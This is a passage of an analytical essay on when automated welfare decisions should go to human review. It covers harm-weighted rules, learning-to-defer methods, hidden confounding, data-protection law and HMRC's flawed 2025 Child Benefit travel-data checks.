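An office that treats all errors alike puts the cost of automation at the group's error rate, about 0.049 per case. That is a tenth of the cost of a review, so automation looks like an easy choice. Weighted by harm, the same errors cost

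0.98 × 0.03 × 1 + 0.02 × 50 = 1.03 per case,

which is about twice the cost of a review. The 200 families bear 97% of it.

Review has to prevent enough of this harm to justify its cost. Write H(x) for the expected harm of automating a case with record x, averaged over the circumstances the record leaves out, and v for the share of that harm that a review prevents. With R as the cost of a review, the rule is:

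review the group if v × H(x) > R.

In the example, v must be above 0.5 / 1.03, or about 49%. A caseworker who found half of the illnesses and caught no other mistakes would prevent 0.5 of harm per case, which is what the review costs. If caseworkers also make new mistakes, such as continuing payments that should stop, the office has to subtract the harm from those mistakes from the harm the caseworkers prevent.

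The office can use this rule if it knows roughly how many families are affected, even if it doesn't know which ones. In the earlier example, a random sample of 600 suspensions gave an estimate of 115 to 345 affected families. Reviews would have to prevent 83% of the harm to be worthwhile if 115 families are affected, but only 29% if 345 are. If caseworkers prevent about 70%, the office can't tell from this sample whether reviews are worthwhile. It could review the whole group while it collects more data, since the most it can lose by reviewing too much is 0.5 per case.

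The figure of 50 is a value judgement, and people will disagree about it. Below about 24, even a perfect review of the group would not prevent enough harm to justify doing it. An office that counts errors without choosing a figure is in effect using 1, because it treats every error as equally serious.

The table compares this rule with a 90% confidence threshold for four hypothetical groups, assuming that reviews prevent 70% of the harm.

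| Group | Confidence | Harm of a wrong decision | Expected harm per case | Confidence rule | Harm rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension after one missed appointment | 95.1% | 1 for most, 50 for the affected families | 1.03 | automate | review |
| Suspension of a household's only income | 97% | 50 | 1.50 | automate | review |
| Suspension over a mismatched address | 80% | 1 | 0.20 | review | automate |
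| Refusal of a small supplement | 85% | 0.2 | 0.03 | review | automate |

The two rules give different results for every group. If the office has too few caseworkers to review every group that qualifies, it can rank the groups by v × H(x) / R, the harm prevented per pound spent on review, and work down the list.

### Rules based on the decision

An office that can't estimate these quantities for every group can still use what it knows about the decision itself. Two simple rules follow from the calculation.

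One rule is to automate grants but not refusals. If the office approves a claim by mistake, it loses some money and can stop paying when it finds out. If it refuses one by mistake, a family may have nothing to live on, and the facts that would make this disastrous are often missing from the record. A mistaken grant can also harm the claimant if the office later demands the money back. Under Robodebt, the Australian government pursued people for supposed overpayments years after they had received the money. The rule therefore works best if the office does not make people who claimed honestly repay money it granted by mistake.

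The safe decision also varies by setting. In an emergency room, admitting a patient unnecessarily usually does moderate harm, while sending the wrong patient home can be fatal. In child protection, closing a case may be the dangerous step, even though nobody has refused the family anything. The designer has to ask which decisions could be grave mistakes because of an unrecorded fact.

The other rule is to require review before any step that is irreversible or ends someone's income. A wrongful suspension does limited harm if the office can restore the payment the same afternoon, but if the claimant has already lost her flat, a back payment will not return it.

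Both rules can waste reviewers' time, because they send obviously correct refusals to a person as well as doubtful ones. But they don't depend on anyone having anticipated the missing fact. A caseworker who speaks to every claimant before stopping their only income might hear about a sick child, a bereavement or something that was never on the office's list.

### Learning to defer

In principle, a system can also learn from past cases which groups benefit from review. Learning to defer aims to do this by training a model together with the rule for handing cases over. Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that detects melanoma but does badly on tumours without pigment. A confidence rule would send those cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should decide despite its low confidence.

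Let s(x) be 1 if a case with record x goes to a person and 0 if the model decides. Training minimises the average of

(1 − s(x)) × (model's loss) + s(x) × (person's loss),

where each loss measures how wrong that decision was. Madras and colleagues prove that if the person's loss is the same in every case, this is equivalent to ordinary rejection with a fixed cost.

The person's decisions may draw on side information, and the training data shows how good those decisions were. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derive the best rule when every error counts the same and review is free:

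defer if P(person is correct | x) ≥ P(model's best answer is correct | x).

Suppose caseworkers discover half of the affected families and are otherwise as accurate as the model. They are right in 96.1% of the group's cases (0.98 × 0.97 + 0.02 × 0.5), compared with 95.1% for the model. The rule therefore defers the group because the system has learned that caseworkers do better on cases with this record, even though it has no information about any child's health.

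The same average can result in no human review. If caseworkers found half of the families but were right about only 95% of the other claimants, their overall accuracy would be 94.1% and the rule would automate all 10,000 cases. The outcome changes because of the 5% error rate among the other 9,800 claimants, even though the caseworkers find sick children as often as before.

As in Madras and colleagues' version, the choice to defer is a function of x, so either the whole group goes to a person or none of it does. Mozannar and Sontag acknowledge that deciding when to defer is hard without the expert's side information.

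Their training method treats "defer" as one more possible answer. If q(· | x) are the probabilities the model assigns to the ordinary answers and to deferral, the loss for each past case is

−log q(correct answer | x) − [1 if the person was right, otherwise 0] × log q(defer | x).

Training raises the probability of the correct answer in every case and also raises the probability of deferral in cases the person got right. Mozannar and Sontag prove that the loss is consistent, meaning that the best solution to this training problem is also the best deferral rule.

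Training the model together with the rule for deferring to a person matters when the model is simple. Mozannar and Sontag describe two groups of cases, one of which an expert classifies perfectly, partly through side information. A model that can only separate the answers with a straight line would do badly if it tried to fit both groups. It should concentrate on the group the expert does not cover and defer the rest.

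This approach depends on the labels, however. If no affected family appeals and the office treats suspension as the right answer for everyone with this record, it will count a caseworker who keeps paying a family as wrong. The system would then learn to keep cases away from the caseworkers who handle them best. Stakes raise a similar problem. The general version of Mozannar and Sontag's objective lets some errors count more than others, so a designer could give an affected family's case 50 times the weight, but only if someone had found out which past cases those were, for example through random reviews.

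*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) extends the method to choose both who handles a case and what information that person receives, accounting for the resources needed to provide it. The same information may help one expert correct a mistake but add little for another. In the suspension example, this suggests estimating the resources needed for a caseworker with the file separately from those for a caseworker with the file and a phone call, since the two options may prevent very different shares of the harm.

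### How routing affects reviewers

All these calculations treat the reviewers' accuracy as fixed. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) found in *Too Much of the Same* that it can depend on which cases the system sends them.

Three deferral methods were first tested on chest X-rays, where only about 3% of the training images showed a collapsed lung caused by trapped air. When the systems deferred about 10% of all images, they deferred between 38% and 48% of the images showing this condition. So these methods can send a large share of rare cases to people when the image shows what makes them different, but a rare fact missing from the record does not make deferral more likely.

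The researchers then asked 226 people to classify 150 pictures of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. Participants correctly classified 62% of the smooth galaxies when 90% of the pictures showed smooth ones, 72% when half did, and 79% when 10% did. Participants in the uneven conditions were more likely to switch answers wrongly after a long run of identical ones, which suggests that they distrusted the run. The researchers describe this explanation as exploratory, and their analysis found no significant overall effect of the proportion of smooth galaxies on accuracy.

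Earlier research on visual search, which Pesenti and colleagues review, found the opposite danger, that airport screeners and people reading mammograms miss more targets when targets are rare, typically below about 10% of cases. A caseworker reviewing the whole suspension group would find a seriously ill child in one case out of 50, or 2%. It's unclear which effect would be stronger in a welfare office, where staff are trained and speak to claimants. But an office should not assume that caseworkers who do well on a varied caseload will do equally well on thousands of similar files.

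The office should therefore measure v under the rule it intends to use. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (2024) uses causal inference to estimate how much having people handle some of the cases changes a system's performance. Some estimates of this kind compare only cases just on either side of the threshold, so an estimate around a 90% threshold would provide little evidence about a group whose score is 95%. For that group, the office could have caseworkers review a few hundred randomly chosen cases in the normal way, then have a separate team investigate the same cases thoroughly before any payment stops.

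### Learning from past decisions with unrecorded reasons

Learning to defer requires the right answer for each past case, but an office often knows only what happened after the action it took. Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams*, adapt deferral to this situation by training a routing rule on past actions and their results. They also suggest that when people consistently take the same action in similar cases, this may reflect expertise. In a welfare office, staff might also act consistently because nobody asked claimants why they had missed their appointments.

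Hidden confounding is also a problem. It occurs when an unrecorded fact influences both the action and the result. Suppose caseworkers kept paying some families after hearing that a child was sick, and those families later fell into debt because of the illness. A model comparing people with the same record might estimate that continued payments lead to debt.

Researchers deal with this by assuming a limit on how strongly the hidden fact influenced past decisions. The usual version, the marginal sensitivity model, sets a number Λ of at least 1 and assumes

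1/Λ ≤ (odds of suspension given x and u) / (odds of suspension given x) ≤ Λ.

If Λ is 1, unrecorded facts had no influence once the record is taken into account. Larger values allow more influence and give a wider range of possible results for each action.

Suppose the office scores a household's finances six months after deciding whether to suspend payments, with higher scores being better. For claimants with a certain record, the average score might lie between 2 and 6 after a suspension and between 4 and 9 if payments continue. The ranges overlap, so suspension could be better or worse. *Quantifying Ignorance in Individual-Level Causal-Effect Estimates under Hidden Confounding* (2021) proposes withholding a recommendation when the model cannot tell which action is better. In a test on a standard dataset about an infant health programme, with one variable hidden, the error rate among the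 remaining recommendations fell as the system withheld recommendations for more of the cases most exposed to hidden confounding.

This rule ignores how good the human decision-maker is. *When to Act and When to Ask*, by Ghoummaid and Shalit, accounts for this by assigning a penalty to each action and to deferring. The penalty for an action is the best result the other action might have brought minus the worst result this one might bring. In the example, the penalty is 9 − 2 = 7 for suspension and 6 − 4 = 2 for continued payment. In the more cautious of the paper's two versions, the penalty for deferring is the worst result for the action the person did not take minus the result that actually followed. If a caseworker kept paying and the household scored 8, deferring has a penalty of 2 − 8 = −6, the lowest of the three. If the caseworker suspended the payment and the household scored 1, deferring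 has a penalty of 4 − 1 = 3, and continued payment has the lowest penalty. A model trained on many such cases learns which records to defer.

In *A Causal Target for Learning to Defer Under Hidden Confounding*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) object that these costs use each person's actual result, which partly reflects luck. They base the probability of deferral on how much the two ranges overlap, so the example above, with an overlap of 2 in a total span of 7, would be less likely to be deferred than a case whose ranges nearly coincided. The relative positions and widths of the ranges determine the probabilities of the two actions. They report better decision outcomes than earlier methods, and better choices of which cases to defer.

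The tests of both methods used synthetic and semi-synthetic data, so they don't show how the methods would perform in an office where nobody knows the hidden facts. Both methods also assume that a person who receives a deferred case will act as people did in the past data. That may stop being true once a system has made most of the decisions for several years and the experienced caseworkers have left.

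Choosing Λ is especially hard when the hidden fact is rare but decisive. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that caseworkers suspended payments to half of the affected families and 99% of everyone else with the same record. The odds of suspension were about 50 to 1 for the group as a whole and 1 to 1 for the affected families, so Λ would have to be at least 50. A value that high could widen the ranges so much that the system deferred many groups. A much lower value would give narrower ranges, but they would rest on a false assumption. Ghoummaid and Shalit note that researchers are still working out how to set Λ, and that a designer can tune it to reach a desired rate of deferral. In that case the office's staffing determines Λ, which is then a poor measure of how strong the hidden facts are.

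Like learning to defer, these methods give two claimants with the same x the same decision, except that Li and colleagues' method gives them the same probability of deferral.

### Finding groups where people add information

Another approach is to ask where human judgment improves on every available model, and to send those groups to a person. In their work on human expertise in prediction, Alur and colleagues begin by dividing records into a multicalibrated partition. Each group in it is an indistinguishable set of the kind described earlier, in which no model's output has a covariance with the outcome above α. The method then has three steps:

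1. Within each group, collect past human judgments and outcomes.
2. Fit a regression that predicts the outcome from the human judgment alone.
3. For a new case, use the record to find its group, ask a person for a judgment, and apply that group's regression.

Write Y for the outcome and Ŷ for the person's judgment, both between 0 and 1. Alur and colleagues prove that in every group, and for every model f in the class,

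error of the regression + 4 × Cov(Y, Ŷ)² ≤ error of f + 2α,

where error means average squared error. The 4 appears because a quantity between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4. If human judgment has no covariance with the outcome in a group, the regression gives it no weight, so poor judgment there does no harm.

In the suspension example, suppose caseworkers would keep paying half of the affected families and, for unrelated reasons, 1% of everyone else. A proposed suspension is right 96% of the time when a caseworker agrees with it, but only 48% of the time when she disagrees. The office can't tell which cases she would disagree with unless she looks at each one. It can, however, use a sample to find out which groups show such a difference, then send only those groups for review.

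In the X-ray study described earlier, the method identified 148 of 500 images as a subset in which human judgment could help. All eight models that Alur and colleagues tested reported a collapsed lung in every one of these images. Three radiologists cleared 43%, 48% and 19% of the patients in this group without a collapsed lung, but they also missed 16%, 27% and 7% of those who had one.

Those percentages correspond to 106 patients with the condition and 42 without. The models were therefore right about 106 of the 148 patients, and the radiologists were right about 107, 97 and 107. The radiologists did better than the models on the measure the researchers used, a correlation between judgment and outcome, but by number of correct answers, two were barely better and one was worse. Whether a hospital should send this group to a radiologist depends on how it weighs a missed diagnosis against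 a false alarm. The radiologists in the experiment had only the X-ray, so any advantage came from reading it differently, not from other information.

In a separate experiment, a model predicted from photographs which groups had succeeded at an escape-room puzzle. Its accuracy was 72.2%, compared with 67.3% for the best set of human participants. Human judgment was still informative within every set of photographs that the model scored alike, which a comparison of average accuracy would not have shown.

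Alur and colleagues used this idea to build routing rules in their emergency-room study. They divided patients with gastrointestinal bleeding into seven groups that no simple decision tree could usefully split further. For each group, a hospital could admit everyone, discharge everyone or leave the decision to the physician, which gives 3⁷ = 2,187 possible rules. They tested the rules on 724 patients whose data they had not used to form the groups.

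One emergency-room rule admitted everyone in the highest-risk group and left all other decisions to physicians. It automated 7.6% of decisions and matched the physicians' results exactly, because the physicians had also admitted everyone in that group. The rule is similar to automating grants, since an automatic admission carries little risk for these patients.

Another rule required physician input for only one of the seven groups and automated 86% of decisions. It admitted 53.6% of the patients who turned out not to need admission, compared with 77.0% for physicians. But it admitted only 97.4% of the patients who had an adverse outcome, compared with 99.7% for physicians. Alur and colleagues caution that the rule may be inappropriate for real use because clinical guidelines require at least 99%.

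If 42% of the test patients had an adverse outcome, as in the full dataset, the second rule would avoid about 98 unnecessary admissions and miss about seven more patients in need, or about 14 avoided admissions for each additional missed patient. A hospital that considers a missed patient more than 14 times as bad as an unnecessary admission should reject the rule unless the physicians' time it saves outweighs the additional harm.

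Adding physicians' judgment in all seven groups did not significantly reduce the average squared error, so the case for human review is limited to particular groups. The method measures whether human judgment improves predictions, but a group with little room for improvement may still contain people whom a mistake would badly harm. An office using the method would still need the harm calculation to decide whether the improvement justified the review.

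### Fairness to people outside the reviewed groups

Better information about groups can leave some people worse off. In an earlier example, 120 of the 200 affected families had claimed for hospital travel, along with 98 other claimants. The expected harm of automating one of these 218 cases is 27.5, so the office should review them. The other 9,782 cases include the remaining 80 affected families, but the expected harm is only 0.44 per case, less than the cost of a review. Without the travel data, the office would have reviewed all 10,000 cases. If it uses the data and follows the harm rule, it will automate the 9,782 cases, and those 80 families will lose their review.

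Reuben Binns, a computer scientist who works on data protection, gives a reason to object to reviewing only some cases, even if doing so reduces total harm. In *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022), he discusses individual justice, the idea that a decision-maker should assess each case on its own merits. He argues that this requires human judgment, because a statistical model, however accurate, decides by generalising from other people's cases. Reviewing some claimants' cases but not others' can therefore be unfair in itself.

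A defender of the harm rule could answer that caseworkers' time is limited, and that spending it where it prevents the most harm also treats people fairly. This is a strong reply when the alternative is random review. Reviewing a random 5% of the 9,782 claimants would take about 489 reviews, reach about four of the 80 families, and give each claimant only a 5% chance of individual attention.

Rules based on the decision are better at treating people with the same stakes equally. If a person reviews every suspension that ends a household's income, two families facing the same loss get the same treatment, even if only one of them filled in a travel form. This requires more reviews, but the office can reasonably choose it even where, based on the harm calculation alone, automation would be better.

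### What the law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. Stopping a family's benefits almost certainly has such an effect. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent.

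This is hard to apply to a system that sends only some cases to a person. In *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021), Binns and the legal scholar Michael Veale call attention to selective automation, in which a process has adequate human input in general but none for some people. The welfare office could truthfully say that trained caseworkers review its doubtful suspensions, but the decision is still fully automated for the 10,000 claimants whose score is 95%.

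Binns and Veale also ask whether an effect must actually occur to count as significant, or whether a possible effect is enough. The answer matters for an office that automates only approvals. If only actual effects count, a claimant whom the system approves may be unable to show a significant adverse effect, even though the same process could have put her claim in the queue for refusal. Binns and Veale expect courts and regulators to struggle to find interpretations that are clear, fair and consistent.

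In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. Article 22 may therefore still apply when an office has a caseworker sign off whatever the system proposes.

The UK has moved away from the EU's approach. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in UK law with Articles 22A to 22D, which define a decision as solely automated if it involves no meaningful human involvement. Organisations now have more freedom to automate significant decisions, provided they tell people about the decisions and let them respond, contest the result and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits apply if a decision relies even partly on sensitive data such as health information. An agency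 that added a field recording whether a child is in hospital would have to check whether its automatic suspensions now fell under those limits.

Under the EU's AI Act, AI systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or withdraw essential benefits are high-risk. Once the duties for such systems apply, providers will have to design them so that people can oversee them effectively and override their output, and the authorities will have to assign competent staff to do so. These duties do not require a person to review each decision.

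So an office could comply with all these laws and still suspend payments to the 200 families automatically, as long as it had legal authority and offered the required safeguards. Those safeguards mostly help people who respond to a decision or ask for a person to review it, and parents at a hospital bedside may not do either in time.

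## Asking for missing facts before a decision takes effect

The harm rule reaches the 200 families only by sending all 10,000 cases to a caseworker. The parents already know why the suspension would be wrong, so the office could ask them before it stops the payment. In its 2025 Child Benefit checks, described earlier, HMRC stopped the payments before asking.

### Flights that nobody took

HMRC pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. It may hear nothing from a family between the first claim and the child's sixteenth birthday, so it relies on parents to report a move abroad. To find parents who hadn't, it used Home Office travel records. These came mainly from details that airlines collect before departure, so they showed that someone planned to fly, not that they had left. They also missed returns by sea, rail or land. According to the National Audit Office, the Home Office told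 HMRC that it could use the records to start an enquiry but not to settle where someone lived.

In a 2024 pilot, HMRC sent the Home Office a random sample of 200,000 Child Benefit claimants, and the Home Office found 4,262 who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. Experienced staff searched payroll tax records and removed the 12% of matches who still had a job in the UK. After a few other exclusions, HMRC suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 claimants and asked them to prove that they lived in the UK. It decided that 61% of them were ineligible, compared with 50% in its other Child Benefit checks.

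When HMRC expanded the scheme in August 2025, the experienced staff were not available in time. HMRC thought the payroll check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them, so it moved the check to the end of the enquiry. It also rewrote the letter, sending 14 pages with more than 70 questions to anyone who had travelled to a country in the European Economic Area and six pages to other travellers. HMRC had not tested the long version. To prove that they lived in the UK, claimants had to send return tickets, bank statements, a letter from a school and a patient summary from a doctor. HMRC also accidentally extended the travel data from 12 months to five years, and noticed only after the rollout had begun.

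By October, HMRC had opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended payment in every one. One family had never boarded their flight because their child had a seizure at the departure gate, according to *'Disastrous' anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* in The Detail, a Belfast news site that investigated the scheme with the Guardian. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands without Child Benefit* describes a woman who was too ill to take a trip to Portugal in October 2023 and spent eight weeks in hospital. Two years later, HMRC wrote to say that she had left the country. She had worked for the same company for 30 years, so the payroll check would probably have cleared her, and a 12-month window would have excluded her trip.

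By April 2026, HMRC had confirmed 38% of the suspended claimants as ineligible, while 59% were eligible or had passed a simpler payroll check that it introduced in October. The comparable figures for the pilot were 54% and 46%. (The pilot's 61% leaves out the people whom the payroll check removed.)

HMRC attributes this drop to its decision to let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents. The five-year window may also have produced more mistaken matches, and the new payroll check was less strict than the original. Because several things changed at once, we can't tell from the figures how much each contributed. The missing payroll check doesn't explain the drop, because both sets of figures include the people it cleared, whenever HMRC ran it.

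An early payroll check would have spared only some people a suspension. The pilot included this check, and HMRC still suspended payments to 1,411 claimants who turned out to be eligible.

In the HMRC child benefit case, the record lacked the deciding fact, which was whether the family had actually left, and the family could have supplied it. The case is not evidence of how well confidence or novelty scores work, because the scheme used data matching and the National Audit Office reports no such scores. The OECD's *HMRC AI System Wrongly Cuts Child Benefits for Thousands* (2025) still lists it as an AI incident because the system automatically flagged people from their travel data.

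HMRC restarted the checks in March 2026. It now writes to people and gives them a month to reply before it suspends a payment. If they don't reply, it suspends the payment and waits another month before making a final decision. The payroll check comes first again, and the travel data includes ferries and the Channel Tunnel. The new form has 15 questions, some of which apply only to certain groups, and people who did not travel as planned can sign a declaration saying so. HMRC asks for two pieces of evidence instead of four. The National Audit Office published its report in June, before there were results from the new process.

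The month's notice would have cost about £1.5 million in payments to all 9,010 ineligible claimants, compared with the £60 million that HMRC estimates the first rollout saved. This assumes each family has the average 1.7 children and receives about £40 a week at current rates.

### Ways to learn a missing fact

Checking a second source requires nothing from the claimant and works even if she never opens her post, but it can only find facts that someone has recorded. Payroll records don't cover the self-employed, such as a university lecturer in The Detail's report who had postponed a work trip to Mexico. HMRC has looked at tax returns, border entry data and credit reference files, but has not yet found another source that reliably shows where people live. In the suspension example, the department that pays care allowances might know about some of the 200 families but not about a child who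 went into hospital last week.

Advance notice gives a claimant time to correct the office's information before the decision hurts her. The notice should say what the office intends to do, when and why, and what would change the decision. It should also allow for slow post. The Detail reports that one adviser who commented on HMRC's new letters thought a month was tight because HMRC's letters can take weeks to arrive.

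A notice period helps less if failing to reply by the deadline is treated as an answer. In 2026 HMRC wrote to about 1.5 million parents of older teenagers to ask whether their child would stay in education. HMRC's *Extend Child Benefit for your teen before 31 August* explains that payments would stop automatically for anyone who had not responded by that date. Parents who don't reply to that letter may well have a teenager who has left education, but a parent who doesn't reply after a missed appointment could be at a hospital bedside.

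The office can also put an open question in the notice, such as "Is there anything we should know before we decide?" This is the only way to learn about a circumstance that was not on anyone's list of deciding facts. A specific question is easier to answer and process. For example, another adviser suggested that HMRC ask people whether they had travelled. One short message can include both kinds of question.

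Some people will find it hard to explain themselves in writing, or not want to describe a dying child on a form. They should be able to ask to speak to a person at any stage without giving a reason. But this only helps if the person who answers can act on what they hear. The woman who had been in hospital rang the helpline and explained everything, and says "they weren't interested". Privacy International's *HMRC 'function creep' means spying on your travel plans to block benefits* mentions another woman, whose airline had cancelled her flight. HMRC did not believe her when she told them. It later set up a dedicated team for these calls.

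Finally, caseworkers and outside advisers can report a problem on behalf of someone who would never answer a letter. Advisers may also notice a pattern first, since three clients with unused plane tickets suggest a fault in the data. HMRC had held only one meeting with advice groups about its plans, in January 2025. That October, after journalists started calling, one adviser had to email officials to ask whether HMRC was checking flight records.

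Other UK benefits may have a check of this kind. The Public Law Project (2024) published a letter threatening legal action against the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most of the country's benefits. The letter cites guidance that seems to tell staff to look for signs of vulnerability before they suspend a claim flagged by an automated process. The claimant, the Work Rights Centre, doubted that this was protecting people. This is one side's argument, not a court's finding, but it raises a fair question about whether flagging someone as vulnerable actually stops the suspension.

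### Choosing the question

People will not answer an unlimited number of questions, so the office has to choose. The usual test is the value of information, which is the amount that an answer is expected to save by leading to a better decision:

value of a question = expected cost of the best action without the answer − expected cost of the best action with it, averaged over the possible answers.

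A question is worth asking if its value outweighs the burden of asking it. It has no value if every possible answer would lead to the same action.

The last section measured harm in units of one ordinary wrongful suspension, with 50 for a family with a seriously ill child and 0.5 for a review. For simplicity, suppose that a review prevents all the harm. Without any answers, suspending everyone costs 1.03 per claimant and reviewing everyone costs 0.5, so review is the better action. Now suppose that the office asks whether a child in the household is seriously ill, and everyone answers truthfully. It reviews the 2% who say yes and suspends the rest, who have a 3% chance of an ordinary error:

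0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.03 = 0.04.

The question is therefore worth about 0.46 per claimant, which is far more than a text message costs.

A second question, about whether the appointment letter arrived, is worth much less. Even if it identified every remaining error, it would save only about 0.015 per claimant, because each of those errors has a harm of 1 and reviewing it counts as 0.5. That is less than the 0.02 counted for sending a second message. The question might be worth adding to the first message, unless it put people off replying. By the same test, most of HMRC's 73 questions had little value for a family that had never boarded its flight.

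Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, show how to estimate the value of information from data. At least two people judge each past case, one with an extra piece of information and one without it. If r₀(x) is the expected loss without the information and r₁(x) the expected loss with it, then

VoI(x) = r₀(x) − r₁(x).

The researchers prove that when there is only enough money to provide the information in some cases, the best policy is to provide it where this value is highest, as long as the value is positive. It can be negative because a real decision-maker may be confused by unhelpful information or rely on it too much, whereas an ideal one could ignore it.

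Their study examines showing information to a decision-maker rather than getting it from a claimant, so it doesn't account for the chance that the claimant won't answer. VoI(x) depends only on the record, so an office can use it to decide which groups to ask and what to ask them, but not to identify which families have a sick child.

### Messaging all 10,000 claimants

Suppose the office sends everyone in the group a message before suspending their payments, at a cost of 0.02 each. Of the 200 affected families, 60% reply, and so do 5% of the other 9,800 claimants. A caseworker reviews every case in which someone replied:

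- The messages cost 10,000 × 0.02 = 200.
- The 120 families and 490 other claimants need 610 reviews, which cost 305.
- The reviews prevent 120 × 50 = 6,000 of harm.

The net gain is about 5,500. Reviewing all 10,000 cases would prevent all the expected harm (10,294) but cost 5,000, for a net gain of about 5,300. The table adds two lower reply rates. It leaves out any ordinary errors that caseworkers would catch among the people who replied. Including them would add about 15 to each message row at the usual 3%.

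| What the office does | Affected families reached | Reviews | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews everyone | 200 | 10,000 | 5,294 |
| Sends a message; 60% of affected families reply | 120 | 610 | 5,495 |
| Sends a message; 30% reply | 60 | 550 | 2,525 |
| Sends a message; 10% reply | 20 | 510 | 545 |

The message is worth sending if even 5% of the affected families reply. It does better than reviewing everyone if more than about 58% reply. These figures overstate the benefit of full review, though. If caseworkers prevented only 70% of the harm, the net gain from reviewing everyone would fall to about 2,200. Reviews that follow a reply may prevent more than 70%, because the parents have already mentioned the illness.

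The two approaches also leave different people unprotected. With a 60% reply rate, 80 families still lose their payments, and they may be the ones in the most trouble. An office could therefore reasonably prefer the full review, even though its net gain is slightly lower.

### People who do not reply

The parents of a child in intensive care may not open a letter from the benefits office for weeks. Amnesty International interviewed a UK claimant who couldn't open the letters the benefits system sent to her phone and couldn't afford a tablet. It also found that language barriers and long phone waits hindered people. HMRC offered telephone interviews in its pilot but dropped them because so few people attended. When Australia's government told people they could ask for a review of their Robodebt recovery fees, about 4% made contact.

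Silence is therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong. If 30% of the affected families reply, 140 of the 9,450 people who don't reply have a seriously ill child, or 1.5%, which is only slightly below the 2% in the whole group. In its pilot, HMRC stopped payments to people who didn't respond, and The Detail reports that about 14% of the pilot's findings of ineligibility were overturned on appeal.

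The office can apply the harm rule again to the people who don't reply. If 60% of the affected families reply, suspending a claimant who didn't has an expected harm of about 0.46, slightly less than the cost of a review. If only 30% reply, the expected harm is about 0.77, so the office should review everyone who didn't reply.

The office can't tell which situation it is in from the total number of replies. It would receive 610 replies in the first case and 550 in the second, and could easily mistake the difference for a change in how many other people wrote in. To find out, it has to follow up a random sample of the claimants who didn't reply in another way, as it would with people who don't respond to a random review. It should do this before relying on the message, because all the figures in the table assume a reply rate that the office hasn't measured yet.

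### False claims

People who should lose their payment also have a reason to reply, and some will invent an illness. In the example, if about 9% of the other claimants reply instead of 5%, sending the message is no longer better than reviewing everyone, though it is still much better than suspending everyone without asking.

HMRC's experience suggests that false claims can be expensive. If telephone confirmation explained the whole difference between the pilot and the rollout in the National Audit Office's figures, it would have let about 3,800 ineligible people keep their benefit. HMRC expects to save roughly £6,300 for each ineligible claim it ends, so telephone confirmation could have cost up to £24 million, many times the cost of a month's notice. The true figure is probably lower, because the wider travel window and looser payroll check may explain part of the difference.

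An office can delay a suspension when someone replies, without taking their word as final. A caseworker looks at the case during the delay and can ask for evidence if the story is doubtful or the case falls into a random sample for closer checking. Someone who gives a false reply then usually gets a few more weeks of benefit, and the office has to do a review. The evidence has to be something an honest person can produce. A hospital appointment letter is reasonable, but proof that somebody did not take a flight two years ago is much harder to find.

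### Language models that ask questions

A reply such as "things are difficult at home" needs a follow-up question. An office that receives hundreds of replies might use a language model to ask such questions, but by default these models tend to guess. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,000 real queries to a commercial AI assistant. More than half lacked critical information, but the models examined asked a question in fewer than 11% of those cases, and larger models were not clearly better. The paper attributes this to training that rewards direct answers. It also cites a 2025 study by Laban and colleagues in which accuracy fell by 39% when users gave their instructions in fragments.

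To train a model to ask questions, Zhang and colleagues removed parts of complete requests, so they knew exactly what was missing. At each point in a conversation, another language model wrote several possible questions and a simulated user answered them. A question scored points for the facts it brought out and for the quality of the final answers it later made possible. A question that brought out nothing lost points for wasting a turn. Training then favoured the questions that scored better than the alternatives at the same point. This method is close to the value of information, extended over several questions.

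The trained model obtained missing information for more than 88% of the vague requests, without asking needless questions when a request was complete. That is a large improvement, but the simulated user knew every missing fact and revealed it whenever the model asked about it. A frightened or exhausted parent may not know the missing facts, or may not mention them when asked.

A more basic limit is that the model may not recognize when it needs to ask. "Help me work on this article" is obviously incomplete because it doesn't say what the person wants done, but a record with one missed appointment looks complete. A model that asks only when something seems to be missing would pass all 10,000 suspensions, just as a confidence score does. The office should therefore always ask before suspending someone, and leave only the follow-up questions to the model.

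Software can also look for the missing fact without asking anyone. *Asking for What Was Never Requested* (2026) studies AI agents that search for missing information in the evidence they can retrieve. This automates checking a second source, and it has the same weakness when nobody has recorded the fact.

### Finding people at risk in messages and letters

Some claimants have already told the office what is wrong in a message that nobody has read yet. DWP has two tools for finding such messages.

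The first searches the online journal where people on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, write to their case managers. It checks about two million messages a month for words and phrases that suggest a risk of harm, according to PublicTechnology's *DWP deploys algorithm for UC journals to detect risk of harm* (2025). Each word or phrase has a weight, and if the resulting score is above a threshold, the message appears in red on the case manager's screen. Previously, experienced staff flagged messages by hand, which took more than 24 hours.

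The tool is simpler than a language model. Only 15.3% of the messages it flags are urgent, but it flags 79.7% of all urgent messages. About 1% of the messages in its training data were urgent. If the same is true of live messages, the tool flags about 103,000 a month, of which nearly 16,000 are urgent, and misses about 4,000 other urgent ones. A flagged message is then about 15 times as likely to be urgent as an average one. That is useful because case managers read every message and use the flags only to decide which to read first. The same error rates would be unacceptable if they read only the flagged messages.

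Unusual spelling can also mislead the tool, according to PublicTechnology. This is a worry if people who struggle with writing are more likely to need help.

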